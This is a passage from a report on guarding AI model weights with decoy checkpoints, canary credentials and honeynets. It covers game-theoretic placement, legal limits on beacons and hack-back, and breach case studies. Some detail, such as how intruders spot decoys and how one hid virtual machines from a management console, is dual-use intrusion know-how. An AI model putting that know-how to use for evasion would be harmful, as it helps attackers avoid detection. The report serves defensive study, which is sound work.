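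4 × (1 − f) / (1 − q)

*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) assumes a test that correctly identifies 90% of real servers and 70% of honeypots. At those rates, the lab would need more than 12 decoys instead of more than four.

An intruder who can recognise decoys is also harder to detect. If he recognises and skips each of the three decoys 70% of the time, but never skips a real checkpoint, his chance of opening four folders without an alert rises from 12% to 58%, assuming he judges each decoy separately. If the decoys share a flaw, so that he recognises either all of them or none, the chance rises to 74%. The lab can avoid this further increase by building its decoys in different ways.

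### Randomising between two stores

Suppose the lab can maintain only one decoy and must place it in one of two stores. A checkpoint in the serving store is worth 10 to the intruder, and an older one in the archive is worth 5. For simplicity, assume the decoy always stops an intruder who enters its store.

If the lab always protects the serving store, an intruder who knows this attacks the archive and gains 5. If it always protects the archive, he attacks the serving store and gains 10. If the lab instead protects the serving store with probability 2/3 and the archive with probability 1/3, he expects 10 × 1/3 from attacking the serving store or 5 × 2/3 from attacking the archive, about 3.3 either way. This is less than he gains against either fixed choice, even if he knows the odds.

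The intruder's best plan is to enter the serving store with probability one third. The two plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only his own plan. The game is also zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. The lab can choose the decoy's location at random once and leave it there if the intruder attacks only once and doesn't know which location was chosen.

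### The share of systems that are decoys

Carroll and Grosu (2011) study a signalling game in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*. In such a game, one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a message about it. Here, the defender knows which systems are honeypots and can disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. The attacker sees only how she presents each system.

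*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) analyses an adapted version in which the share of honeypots is fixed and the attacker either attacks or withdraws. No equilibrium exists in which the defender truthfully reveals which systems are honeypots, because the attacker would use that information against her. In the simplest equilibria, she presents every system the same way, so he decides based only on the share of honeypots. He always attacks if the share is below a threshold and always withdraws if it is above. In the paper's numerical example, the defender's payoff jumps as honeypots go from 40% to 41% of the network, the same threshold as in the simple game above.

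*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) reports that the defender can sometimes do better by revealing part of the truth. Pawlick and Zhu also modelled an attacker with a detector that sometimes exposes a false description, and found that the detector could occasionally raise the defender's payoff. Because this happens only in some cases, it doesn't justify building bad decoys on purpose.

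A lab would find it hard to avoid leaving any such evidence. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) gives the example of a honeypot in which software simulates activity. An attacker may notice that all its traffic comes from one automated source, or that nobody uses the icons on its desktop.

### How valuable a decoy should look

In Píbil and colleagues' zero-sum honeypot selection game, systems differ in value and the defender decides how valuable each honeypot should appear. The attacker knows the number of honeypots and how likely each mix of real servers is, but not which machines are honeypots.

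They give the example of two real servers worth 4 and 3 and a honeypot made to look as if it is worth 5. A naive attacker goes for the honeypot. A more careful one may decide that it looks too good to be true and attack the server worth 4 instead. The defender therefore does best by varying the honeypots' apparent value at random.

They calculated the best plans for five real servers, up to five honeypots and values from 1 to 4. Making every honeypot look as valuable as possible gained almost nothing after the first, while the best plan improved steadily as honeypots were added. The best plan almost never imitated the least valuable servers, and with more honeypots it gave more weight to the middle values. When the attacker could test three servers before attacking, it favoured the highest value more strongly.

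For the example lab, this is a reason not to make every decoy look like an unreleased flagship model. One could look like last year's final checkpoint and another like a large fine-tuned version. The lab doesn't need a decoy of a small test model, because a thief would be unlikely to want the real one.

### Making real and false systems look alike

*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) uses a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. The defender chooses how each system answers a scan, within technical limits and a budget. The attacker then attacks one system, choosing at random among those that look the same. The game is zero-sum. The defender can't randomise over time because administrators seldom change their networks.

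In their example, three systems are worth 10, 0 and 6 to the attacker. The defender can make the worthless system look like either of the others, but she cannot make those two look like each other. If the worthless system looks like the 10, the attacker can't tell them apart and would get 5 on average by choosing between them, so he takes the 6. If it looks like the 6, he takes the 10. The defender should therefore make the worthless system look like the most valuable one, which limits her loss to 6.

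If all three could look the same, her loss would be their average, about 5.3. Schlenker and colleagues prove that no arrangement can do better than the average against an attacker who knows the scheme, so making everything look identical is best wherever possible. When it isn't, finding the best arrangement becomes very slow on large networks. They offer a quick approximate method that lost no more than about 3.4% in their reported tests.

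The lab could come close to this by giving every checkpoint, real or decoy, a meaningless code as its folder name and keeping the list of codes elsewhere. But evaluation researchers need that list for their work, so an intruder on one of their workstations may be able to read it. The lab would have to show each person only the codes for their own projects, and either leave decoys off the list or give them believable entries.

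Schlenker and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker. A plan made for a naive attacker with fixed preferences did much worse against one who knew the scheme. Planning for the knowledgeable attacker gave up much of the possible advantage against a naive one, but it still limited the damage. For a lab that can't recover stolen weights, this favours assuming that the intruder knows the scheme.

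### Mistakes, learning and repeated play

A standard Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker never makes a mistake. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) instead models an attacker who usually picks good targets but sometimes errs. He chooses a target worth U with probability proportional to e^(λU), where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. At λ = 0, he chooses at random, and at λ = 2, he is about 7.4 times as likely to choose a target as one worth one point less.

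The simulations used networks of eight and 16 systems. In one eight-system game, the defender lost 106.5 points by putting all the deception on the most valuable target, because the attacker chose other targets. The defender lost 87.0 points with random placement and 48.9 with the standard best plan.

A plan that allowed for attackers' mistakes beat the standard plan in all 144 comparisons with error-prone attackers, even when it was computed with the wrong λ. It did 0.12 to 0.24 points worse than the standard plan against some attackers who nearly always chose the best target. In one of the 16-system games the gains were small, at most 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from separate games with rescaled payoffs.

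The standard plan lost mainly because of ties. When two targets are equally attractive, the usual convention is to assume that the attacker picks the one that suits the defender. A thief may value the lab's six copies of the same checkpoint equally, so assuming he will choose the best-guarded one would overstate the plan's protection.

These simulations cover a single attack. Other recent work lets the players learn:

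- *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) uses fictitious play, in which each side assumes that the other will go on acting as it has on average so far. If the share of honeypots starts close enough to the best value, play settles into the best equilibrium.
- *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) has a defender who faces several attackers and revises her beliefs when one of them enters a honeypot.
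- *When to Deceive* (2025) treats timing as part of the defender's choice. The attacker doesn't know which deception is active, if any, and can only form a belief about it.
- *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) trains language models to place honeypots as a network changes.

The 2025 model with several attackers also has a useful formula for placement. A system's value to an attacker is the sum of the values of all the targets, each multiplied by α once for every step needed to reach it, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and each store holds a checkpoint worth 100, a workstation one step from a single store is worth 50, while an administrator's workstation one step from all six stores is worth 300. If the lab has only one canary credential to plant, it should therefore go on the administrator's machine, even though the example intruder started on a researcher's.

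### Whether to announce the decoys

Decoys can't deter an intruder who has never heard of them. In the simple game, he stays away if he believes that more than four of the targets are false, whatever the true number is. Announcing decoys can also make him doubt that the real checkpoints are genuine, which is the other disguise that Carroll and Grosu describe.

But a lab with no decoys could also announce that it has them, so a sceptical intruder may ignore the announcement. The announcement also gives him a reason to test targets before opening them. Using the earlier figures, suppose that without an announcement, intruders open four folders at random and 12% escape detection. With an announcement, those who stay recognise 70% of the decoys, and 58% of these intruders escape detection. The announcement then reduces undetected intrusions only if it drives away at least about 80% of intruders.

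This comparison assumes that the announcement makes intruders careful. A state intruder probably looks for decoys anyway, in which case the lab loses little by admitting that it has some. At least one experiment has tested how people react more directly, by telling some of its participants about the decoys.

Deterrence may also be the wrong aim. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender who can signal how strongly she would retaliate against a cyberattack. In some equilibria the signal deters the attacker, but in another the defender gains by inducing him to attack more. The game has no decoys, but a lab that wants to catch intruders early could face a similar choice, because an intruder who suspects a trap and leaves may return by a route the lab isn't watching.

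A sensible compromise is to say publicly that decoys exist but keep their number, type and location secret. The lab already plans to tell its staff this much, so outsiders will probably hear of it eventually. The decoys should therefore work even against someone who knows they exist.

### When the assumptions fail

The payoffs are the weakest part of the deterrence calculation, because nobody knows how much a foreign intelligence service values the weights or how much it minds losing one stolen token. If the gain were 100 times the loss, the lab would need more than 600 decoys to deter it. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019), in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games*, call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss and that the defender knows the attacker's preferences exactly. Their model relaxes both assumptions. The lab should choose its decoys for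 the alerts they give and treat any deterrence as a bonus, because an alert is useful whatever the intruder hoped to gain.

People don't calculate as the models require, either. Gonzalez (2019) describes a game in which a participant chooses a target and may then see a warning, sometimes false, that someone is monitoring it. A perfectly rational attacker would withdraw whenever he saw the warning. People in laboratory tests behaved quite differently, although mixing false warnings with true ones still reduced the defender's losses compared with giving only true warnings or none. Some real attackers don't choose between targets. The one who broke into Grafana Labs in 2025 ran a program that tested the keys it found, so randomising where decoys were placed would have made little difference. Spreading decoys around still makes sense against both kinds of attacker, since it doesn't depend on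 predicting which target they prefer.

Intruders also sometimes return. Stoll's intruder came back to one system after almost a year. Gonzalez warns that attackers can often discover honeypots that stay in the same place, which is a reason to move them. The lab could do this when it moves or retires real checkpoints, so that the change looks routine.

The assumption that thieves open files at random is also wrong, and the evidence suggests that this helps decoys. With 10 decoys among 100,000 files, as in Ben Salem's experiments, someone opening 100 files at random would have about a 1% chance of touching a decoy, yet all the simulated thieves touched one. They were looking for valuable files, and the decoys had suitable names and locations. Good placement mattered far more than numbers, since adding decoys increased touches by legitimate users much faster than touches by thieves.

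For the example lab, one well-placed decoy in each of the six stores is a reasonable start. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 false alarms a year each, these six would produce about two a year. A second decoy in each store would raise the chance that an intruder opens a decoy before the real checkpoint from 1/2 to 2/3, but it would also double the upkeep and the false alarms. The lab would do better to spend that effort first on making the original six hard to recognise as decoys.

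## Legal limits on decoys, beacons and engagement

In the United States, the example lab's six planned decoys raise few legal problems because they stay on systems that the lab controls. The risk grows when a decoy affects somebody else's computer. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a report from the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, ranks defensive measures roughly by this risk, with honeypots near the safe end, beacons in the middle and raids to recover stolen data at the dangerous end.

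Three federal statutes matter most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets victims sue over it. The Wiretap Act restricts the interception of communications. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) permits companies to monitor and defend their own systems.

### Decoys on the lab's own systems

The lab does not access an intruder's computer when he opens the false manifest on the lab's own system. Aspen Digital's *so you want to hack back*, a legal essay that rates eight tactics under the CFAA, therefore classes honeypots and decoy files as permissible as long as they stay inside the defender's own system.

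The 2015 Act goes further and explicitly permits some defences. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may, despite any other law, operate a "defensive measure" to protect its rights or property on its own information system, or on another company's system with written consent. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines the term as any measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. It excludes measures that destroy, disable, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to systems or data whose owners have not consented.

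A decoy checkpoint with an alert fits this definition easily. But the example lab rents its cloud storage from a provider that owns the machines, so the lab's lawyers should check that the contract allows decoys and the related security tests.

WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) notes that the Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring, but not over operating defensive measures. Someone harmed by a decoy could therefore still sue the lab, although the lab could cite the Act's permission in its defence.

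The Act is in force through 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It has lapsed twice, first on 30 September 2025 and again on 30 January 2026, when the temporary renewal described in Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* ran out. The next extension became law on 3 February and applied retroactively to the original expiry date, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.

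A stopgap budget then extended the Act into December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who wants the Act to address free speech concerns, as a roadblock to a longer renewal. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate has not agreed to it. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing for another stopgap budget, lasting until 31 March, which could extend the Act again.

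If the Act lapsed, ordinary decoys would not become illegal, because the CFAA does not forbid them. But the lab would lose the Act's general permission and its protection from lawsuits over monitoring. Congress made one renewal retroactive, but it does not have to do so again.

### Entrapment and proof

Under US federal law, a decoy planted by a private company acting alone is not entrapment. Entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge, and it applies when the government induces someone to commit a crime that he was not already disposed to commit. Because it is only a defence, an intruder cannot sue the company for it either.

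This could change if the FBI asked the lab to keep a decoy running and told it what to do. The lab might then be acting as the government's agent, and constitutional limits on searches could apply as well. Even so, offering someone an opportunity to commit a crime does not by itself count as inducing it. An intruder who has stolen a token and searched six stores for checkpoints would have difficulty arguing that a decoy folder induced him to commit the crime.

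In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access under the CFAA when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to read. An evaluation researcher who opens a decoy in her own team's store has therefore probably not broken the CFAA. She may not break it even if she reads the real checkpoint there in order to steal it, though she could still be charged with trade-secret theft, as Linwei Ding was. Opening a decoy in a store she has no permission to enter would be clearer evidence of unauthorised access.

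### Honeypots used to attack others

If an intruder uses a lab's decoy server to attack another company, that company may sue the lab for negligence. The company would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care, failed in that duty and caused its loss. In an appendix to *Into the Gray Zone*, the law firm Covington & Burling notes proposals to hold owners of compromised computers liable for attacks launched from them, but says that duty and causation would often be hard to prove.

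A lab that runs a honeypot may be in a weaker position than an ordinary victim of hacking, because it invited intruders onto the server and can hardly say that it didn't foresee them. Blocking every new outgoing connection, as Hammouchi and Lenzini do on their false model servers, reduces both the danger and the legal risk. The lab should record its tests of this block, since an untested block would be poor evidence of reasonable care.

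A honeynet that allows some outgoing traffic for realism needs closer supervision than one that blocks it all. If the lab sees an intruder using the honeynet to attack another company and lets the attack continue in order to learn more, it will have trouble presenting the harm as an accident. LBL also had to choose between stopping an intruder and continuing to watch him, in the case Stoll investigated.

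### Recording an intruder's traffic

The Wiretap Act forbids intentionally intercepting the contents of electronic communications, with several exceptions. A storage log showing that an account read a manifest contains no intercepted message, so the Act has little bearing on it. Recording everything an intruder types into a decoy server needs more care.

The provider exception allows staff of a communications service to intercept messages when necessary to protect the provider's rights or property. This exception fits well when a lab records a thief on its real training cluster, if the lab records only what it needs. It fits a standalone honeynet less well, because a honeynet offers no real service and contains little worth protecting.

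The lab might instead rely on being a party to the communication. The Wiretap Act lets private parties record their own communications unless they intend to commit a crime or a tort. An intruder who sends commands to the decoy server is arguably communicating with the lab. That argument is weaker if the intruder uses the server to relay messages to someone else. Some states, including California, also generally require consent from all parties to a confidential communication.

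The trespasser exception applies only to investigators acting with government authority, so the lab can't use it on its own. Investigators may intercept a trespasser's communications if the computer's owner agrees, the interception is part of a lawful investigation, they reasonably expect the communications to be relevant to that investigation, and they collect only communications to or from the trespasser. Anyone the owner knows to have a contract for access to the computer doesn't count as a trespasser, which would normally rule out using the exception against the lab's employees.

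Covington & Burling also warned that a separate federal ban on devices that capture the source of communications might apply to honeypots. That law has exceptions for providers protecting their property. Aspen Digital classes recording all traffic on one's own network as permissible, but its rating concerns the CFAA, not wiretapping law.

The 2015 Act removes much of this uncertainty while it is in force. A company may monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes regardless of other laws, and the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2015) bars lawsuits over such monitoring. But the lab should make sure its recording also fits one of the older exceptions, in case the Act lapses again.

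The Act covers recording done to protect against cyber threats, which would not include using the same records to see how hard a researcher works. Before the lab shares what it learns about the intruder under the Act, it must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.

### Employees and personal data

In the United States, a lab can resolve much of the legal problem of monitoring staff by giving notice and obtaining consent. A login message can say that the lab records activity on its systems and that continuing means consenting. New York also requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain an acknowledgement. Neither notice has to reveal where the decoys are.

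Some bait creates legal risks. A fake folder about union organising could look like unlawful surveillance, because federal labour law protects employees who organise. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. These laws are another reason to keep hidden identifiers out of whistleblowing channels.

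In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the records as well as the monitoring. An internet address can count as personal data, even when it belongs to an intruder. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest that can justify processing such data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. The lab would need to limit who can see the records and how long it keeps them. The UK has similar rules.

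Covert monitoring of European employees requires particular care. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights emphasised advance notice of the nature and extent of monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket where the employer reasonably suspected serious theft. Giving general notice of decoys, then monitoring a person more closely only if there is evidence against her, would be easier to defend than secretly monitoring all 600 researchers. In Germany, a works council may also have a say before the employer introduces the system.

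Real people's details are a poor choice for decoys. Turning a former researcher's account into a decoy, as Swift suggests, keeps her name and records in use after she has left. The invented contractor avoids this problem, as long as his name doesn't match a former contractor's.

### Files that report from another computer

Unlike a decoy, a beacon crosses a legal boundary, because it can make a computer outside the lab send information back. *Into the Gray Zone* distinguishes two kinds of beacon. A notification beacon alerts the owner when someone tries to take a file off its home network. An information beacon also reports the addresses and network settings of the computers that the stolen file passes through.

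Aspen Digital rates tracking beacons "likely impermissible" under the CFAA because they monitor the attacker outside the victim's systems. The law forbids intentional access without authorisation, and courts have interpreted "access" very broadly. After *Van Buren*, the lab's good purpose in tracing a thief may not matter.

The lab could reply that it planted the file on its own system, the thief moved it, and the thief's software made the connection. As long as the lab sent no further commands, it could argue that it neither intentionally accessed the thief's computer nor knowingly transmitted code to it. Aspen Digital sets out this argument but doesn't claim that a court would accept it.

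The argument seems stronger for some beacons than for others. A document that loads an image from a web server reveals roughly what any web request does. NVIDIA's altered pickle file runs code when someone loads the model, but the code only looks up an internet name. A program that searched the thief's computer to identify him would be much harder to defend, and it could fall outside the 2015 Act's definition because it would give unauthorised access to someone else's system.

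Supporters of beacons want Congress or the Justice Department to settle whether they are legal. *Into the Gray Zone* recommended public guidance on which measures are lawful, and changes to any statute that directly prohibits low-risk or medium-risk measures. It observed that Justice Department officials had called hacking back illegal but had not discussed the legality of beacons. In 2017 the Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* proposed a limited, closely supervised experiment in letting companies do more to identify and respond to hackers.

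Nuala O'Connor, a co-chair of the task force behind *Into the Gray Zone*, disagreed with its more aggressive proposals. She wanted to keep the legal boundary at unauthorised access, because attackers often work through innocent people's computers and defenders may identify the wrong person. She also argued that asking prosecutors to overlook violations would leave companies less certain of the law. She cited the unintended harm from Microsoft's action against two botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which temporarily cut off internet names used by 5 million people. This is better evidence against aggressive countermeasures than against a beacon link in a document, which is a far milder measure.

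The proposed Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have removed much of the legal uncertainty about beacons by exempting those that returned location or identifying data, provided they did not destroy data, impair the attacker's computer or create a back door. It would also have given companies a defence to criminal charges, though not to civil claims, for some intrusions into an attacker's computer, if they notified the FBI first. Representative Tom Graves introduced the bill in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it.

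In the wider debate described by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), some people thought the government's response to growing threats was inadequate and wanted companies to do more, while others saw vigilantism that could lead to escalation. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) had already noted an international "gray" market in such services, including hacking back, but the existence of a market does not make the services lawful.

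The example lab can avoid most of this argument by pointing its document beacons at a server that only its own network can reach. The lab would still learn when someone opened a false planning document on a compromised workstation, but not when a thief opened it elsewhere. A careful thief would open it offline anyway, where no beacon could reach a server.

### Code that acts on the thief's computer

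A decoy that deletes files on a thief's computer carries much greater legal risk than one that reports an address. The CFAA forbids knowingly sending code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment of a system or its data. The argument that the thief moved the file is weaker here because the lab wrote the code to cause harm. The 2015 Act does not protect the lab either, because its definition of a defensive measure excludes those that destroy or disable other people's data.

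The names of these tools can be misleading. Aspen Digital uses "dye packets" for a tool that automatically encrypts the defender's own data, and rates it permissible. O'Connor uses "dye packs" for a tool that involves accessing another computer without authorisation and placing malware on it. A buyer should therefore ask where the code runs and what it changes. False weights that don't work are legally much safer than a checkpoint that attacks the machine loading it.

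American law gives companies no explicit right of self-defence against hackers. A common-law principle sometimes allows people to interfere with another person's property to protect their own, if they reasonably believe this is necessary and the harm is not disproportionate. Covington & Burling suggest that this principle might help a company against some civil claims, but the company could still violate the CFAA. The computer the lab damages may belong to another of the thief's victims.

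### Entering the intruder's systems

Suppose the thief leaves a password for his rented storage account on the researcher's workstation. The lab could log in, find its checkpoint and delete it. This would probably violate the CFAA, even though the lab owns the stolen weights and did not have to crack the password. Deleting the copy might also achieve little, because a capable thief would probably have made others.

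The Justice Department advises victims of cyber incidents not to access or damage other systems that appear to be involved in an attack, but prosecutors have sometimes been lenient. After an intrusion in 2009, Google traced the attackers to a server in Taiwan and reportedly entered it. The US government took no action against Google and praised its investigation. *Into the Gray Zone* found that, by 2016, the government had not prosecuted any company for similar measures. But Google had unusual resources and no identifiable victim had come forward, so a smaller company has little assurance of the same treatment. Taiwan's law might also have applied.

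The security company Sophos has monitored attackers' devices, but those devices ran Sophos's own firewall software. A lab has no such connection to a thief's rented server.

The lawful route is to work through someone with authority over the system. The lab can contact the FBI and ask the storage provider to freeze the account and preserve its contents. It can also seek a court order. Microsoft obtained one in 2020 to disable the servers behind Trickbot, a large malware operation, and another in September 2025 to seize 338 websites belonging to a service that stole passwords. A court order would rarely arrive in time to stop a 13-minute transfer, but it may still help if the weights remain in the rented account.

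US policy does not appear to have shifted towards letting companies do this alone. *Into the Gray Zone* suggested licensing some security firms to take limited measures, and others have proposed "cyber privateers" who would attack criminals with government permission. But according to *Cyber Offense*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration is not asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

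### The UK, the EU and Japan

British law also allows decoys on one's own systems, and in 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre encouraged organisations to try them. The main restriction on going further is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to knowingly cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to a program or data. This could cover a beacon that reads settings on the thief's computer. Unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer are a separate offence, and the Act has no general exception for victims who retaliate. Businesses may intercept traffic on their own systems to detect unauthorised use, but they must make reasonable efforts to tell users that this may happen.

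An EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to access a system without right by breaking a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. They must also punish serious unlawful interference with systems and data. National laws can go further, so a lab with offices in several countries cannot rely on the directive alone. The EU's ePrivacy rules also restrict beacons, because they generally require consent before anyone stores or reads information on a user's device. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines apply those rules to tracking pixels, the hidden images used to detect when someone opens an email or web page, and document beacons often work the same way.

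Japan's active cyber defence legislation, passed in May 2025, allows the government to analyse certain communications data to detect attacks, and allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. An independent commission normally has to approve these operations in advance. The provisions take effect in stages up to 2027. They do not authorise private AI developers to break into servers, and Japan's law against unauthorised computer access still forbids it. A Japanese lab, like an American one, would have to rely on the authorities.

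### Questions for counsel

Before the lab plants a decoy, its lawyers should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who owns each system that holds the decoy, its alert or its recordings, and what has each owner agreed to in writing?
2. Can any part of the decoy run code or collect information on a computer outside the lab? If so, which law permits it in the countries where the file might end up?
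3. If the 2015 Act lapses, which exception to the Wiretap Act covers each recording?
4. What have staff been told about monitoring, and does that satisfy the law where each of them works?
5. Does the decoy use a real person's name, account or data?
6. Could the bait attract a whistleblower or someone organising a union, and who will check for this before anyone accuses an employee?
7. What can an intruder reach from the decoy server, and when did somebody last test the block on outgoing connections?
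8. Has any government agency directed the operation? If so, what are its instructions, and what legal authority does it have?
9. When would an alert start a reporting deadline? National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects a federal rule to take effect in early 2027, requiring covered companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they have occurred. Opening a decoy might not qualify, but access to the real weights through the same account might.
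10. How will the lab preserve the logs and show that nobody has altered them?
11. Who may ask the cloud provider to freeze an outside account at three in the morning, and has that person got the provider's emergency number?

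## Watching a state intruder instead of evicting it

When someone opens the false manifest, the storage service automatically cancels the researcher's token. This protects the real checkpoint in the evaluation team's store, but the intruder's code is still running on her workstation and he may have copied other credentials. The lab can evict him at once, contain and watch him, or move him into a false environment.

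### The first hour after an alert

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Evict at once | Closes every way in that the lab knows about | Warns the intruder, who may return by a way the lab has missed |
| Contain and observe | Can show what else he controls and what he wants | He may get past the containment while staff are watching |
| Move him to a false environment | He can stay for weeks without coming near the real weights | The lab must build it before the break-in, and he may notice the move |

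Waiting makes the most sense against a state intruder, who has probably set up more than one way back in. In August 2025 American agencies and their foreign partners published advice on Chinese state-sponsored groups that keep long-term access to networks. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, says the advice draws on investigations in several countries. The NSA says defenders should understand all of such a group's access before they respond visibly, to have the best chance of removing it completely.

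The advice allows measures that the intruder can't easily recognise as a response. The lab can withdraw access to the weights while leaving the intruder's code on the workstation, and the storage service can return the same message it gives when a token expires normally. A careful intruder may still be suspicious if his token expires seconds after he opens a manifest.

Moving the intruder takes more preparation. The lab could give the researcher a new computer and reconnect the old one to a network of false systems. Somebody would then have to keep using the old computer as she did. MITRE Engage's *Operational Data Template* (2022) includes a role for this, an "operational user" who generates activity to match an invented person's habits.

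The team should try to answer six questions within the hour:

- Has this account, or any other used from the same address, read a real checkpoint?
- Which real weights could he still reach with the credentials on that workstation?
- Does he have administrator's rights anywhere? If so, he may be able to undo the containment or read the responders' messages.
- Do other machines have the same tampered package, or contact the same outside addresses?
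- How much data has left the lab, and how much more could leave before anyone stopped it?
- Who will watch him for the next 24 hours, with authority to cut him off?

The team should evict the intruder if he has read a real checkpoint or if it can't tell which weights he can reach. It has an hour to decide only if it has already blocked outgoing transfers from the stores, because a full copy takes 13 minutes on the lab's faster line.

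### The intruder whom OPM missed

In March 2014, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, learned that someone was taking data from its network, according to SecurityWeek. OPM believed the intruder was in a part of the network that held no personnel data, so it let him stay in order to study him. Krebs on Security (2016) recounts that he later got dangerously close to the files from background investigations for security clearances. OPM evicted him on 27 May, after seeing him put keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' workstations.

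Another intruder had entered on 7 May with a contractor's stolen credentials and installed a back door. OPM did not know about him, and the eviction did not remove him. Over the following months he stole background investigation files, personnel files and fingerprints. CBS News reports that nobody detected the thefts until April 2015, when a contract employee traced the stolen data to an outside address.

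Wagner, an OPM official, defended the timing of the eviction. He said that by late May "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone." Representative Jason Chaffetz, whose committee investigated the breach, argued in Dark Reading's *OPM Breach* that the later theft was preventable. He thought OPM should have secured its data in March and then "pulled the plug". He also believed the two intruders were connected, although OPM had called them unrelated.

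Chaffetz argues more convincingly for securing the data than for evicting the intruder sooner, because an earlier eviction would not by itself have cancelled the contractor's credentials. But OPM's staff had been watching one intruder closely for weeks when the other arrived, and they did not notice him in the remaining 20 days. The example lab could make the same mistake if it watched only the researcher's workstation.

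### MITRE's nine operations

MITRE's main evidence for watching intruders comes from nine of its own elicitation operations, in which it let intruders act to learn from them. Before engagement, it had detected an average of about two indicators of compromise (traces of a break-in, such as a malicious file or an internet address) per operation. With engagement, it collected an average of 40 new pieces of intelligence per operation, according to MITRE Engage.

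That comes to about 18 indicators beforehand and 360 pieces of intelligence afterwards. The results may have varied widely between operations, since eight with ten pieces each and one with 280 would also average 40. MITRE doesn't give dates or explain how it chose the nine, so less productive operations may be missing. It also doesn't define a piece of intelligence, so ten addresses belonging to the same server might count once or ten times.

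The comparison favours engagement almost automatically, because watching an intruder for longer reveals more of what he does. A fairer test would give another team the same number of hours to investigate the same break-ins without deception. MITRE's figures make it likely that engagement reveals much more than the first alert, but they do not show whether the extra information prevented a theft.

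Collecting it also takes work. MITRE expects staff to watch live how the intruder keeps his access and tries to reach other machines. Afterwards they copy the disk and memory, build a timeline, match it to what they saw live, and search public sources for related activity. The example lab would need people for this while others checked the real stores.

### The breach of MITRE's own network

MITRE says its experts have used adversary engagement to defend the organisation for more than a decade. In April 2024 it disclosed that a state intruder had broken into NERVE, an unclassified network it uses for research and prototypes. MITRE later identified the intruder as Chinese.

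The break-in began on 31 December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE breach details reveal attackers’ successes and failures*. The intruder exploited two previously unknown flaws in the product that staff used to connect remotely, then hijacked their sessions to get past multi-factor authentication. He gained administrator rights on the servers that ran NERVE's virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical server). *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how he created virtual machines that did not appear in the normal management console. Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024) reports that he had access for three months. After MITRE detected him, it took the whole network offline.

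In a video released with the announcement, Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, asked the industry to make adversary engagement a routine part of defence, saying it could provide both detection and deterrence. But in the announcement, MITRE (2024) does not claim that a decoy caught this intruder, or say whether NERVE had any. Crumpton and Clancy, whose advice does not mention decoys, recommend comparing the management software's list of virtual machines with the server's own list and investigating any machine that appears only on the server's.

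The breach is therefore not evidence for or against decoys as alarms. It is slight evidence against decoys as a deterrent, because the intruder came even though MITRE had publicised its use of deception for years. But he may not have given MITRE much thought, since the same campaign compromised more than 1,700 organisations.

An AI developer can learn more from the hidden virtual machines. If an intruder had left one in the example lab's cluster, cancelling the token and rebuilding the workstation would not remove him. A false environment that shared physical servers with real systems would also contain an intruder poorly if he gained control of those servers.

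### Sophos and the firewall attackers

Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* (2024) begins with an intrusion at an Indian subsidiary in 2018 and then covers several years of attacks by China-based groups on its customers' firewalls. Sophos could watch the attackers because they developed their attacks on Sophos firewalls, on which the company could install software remotely.

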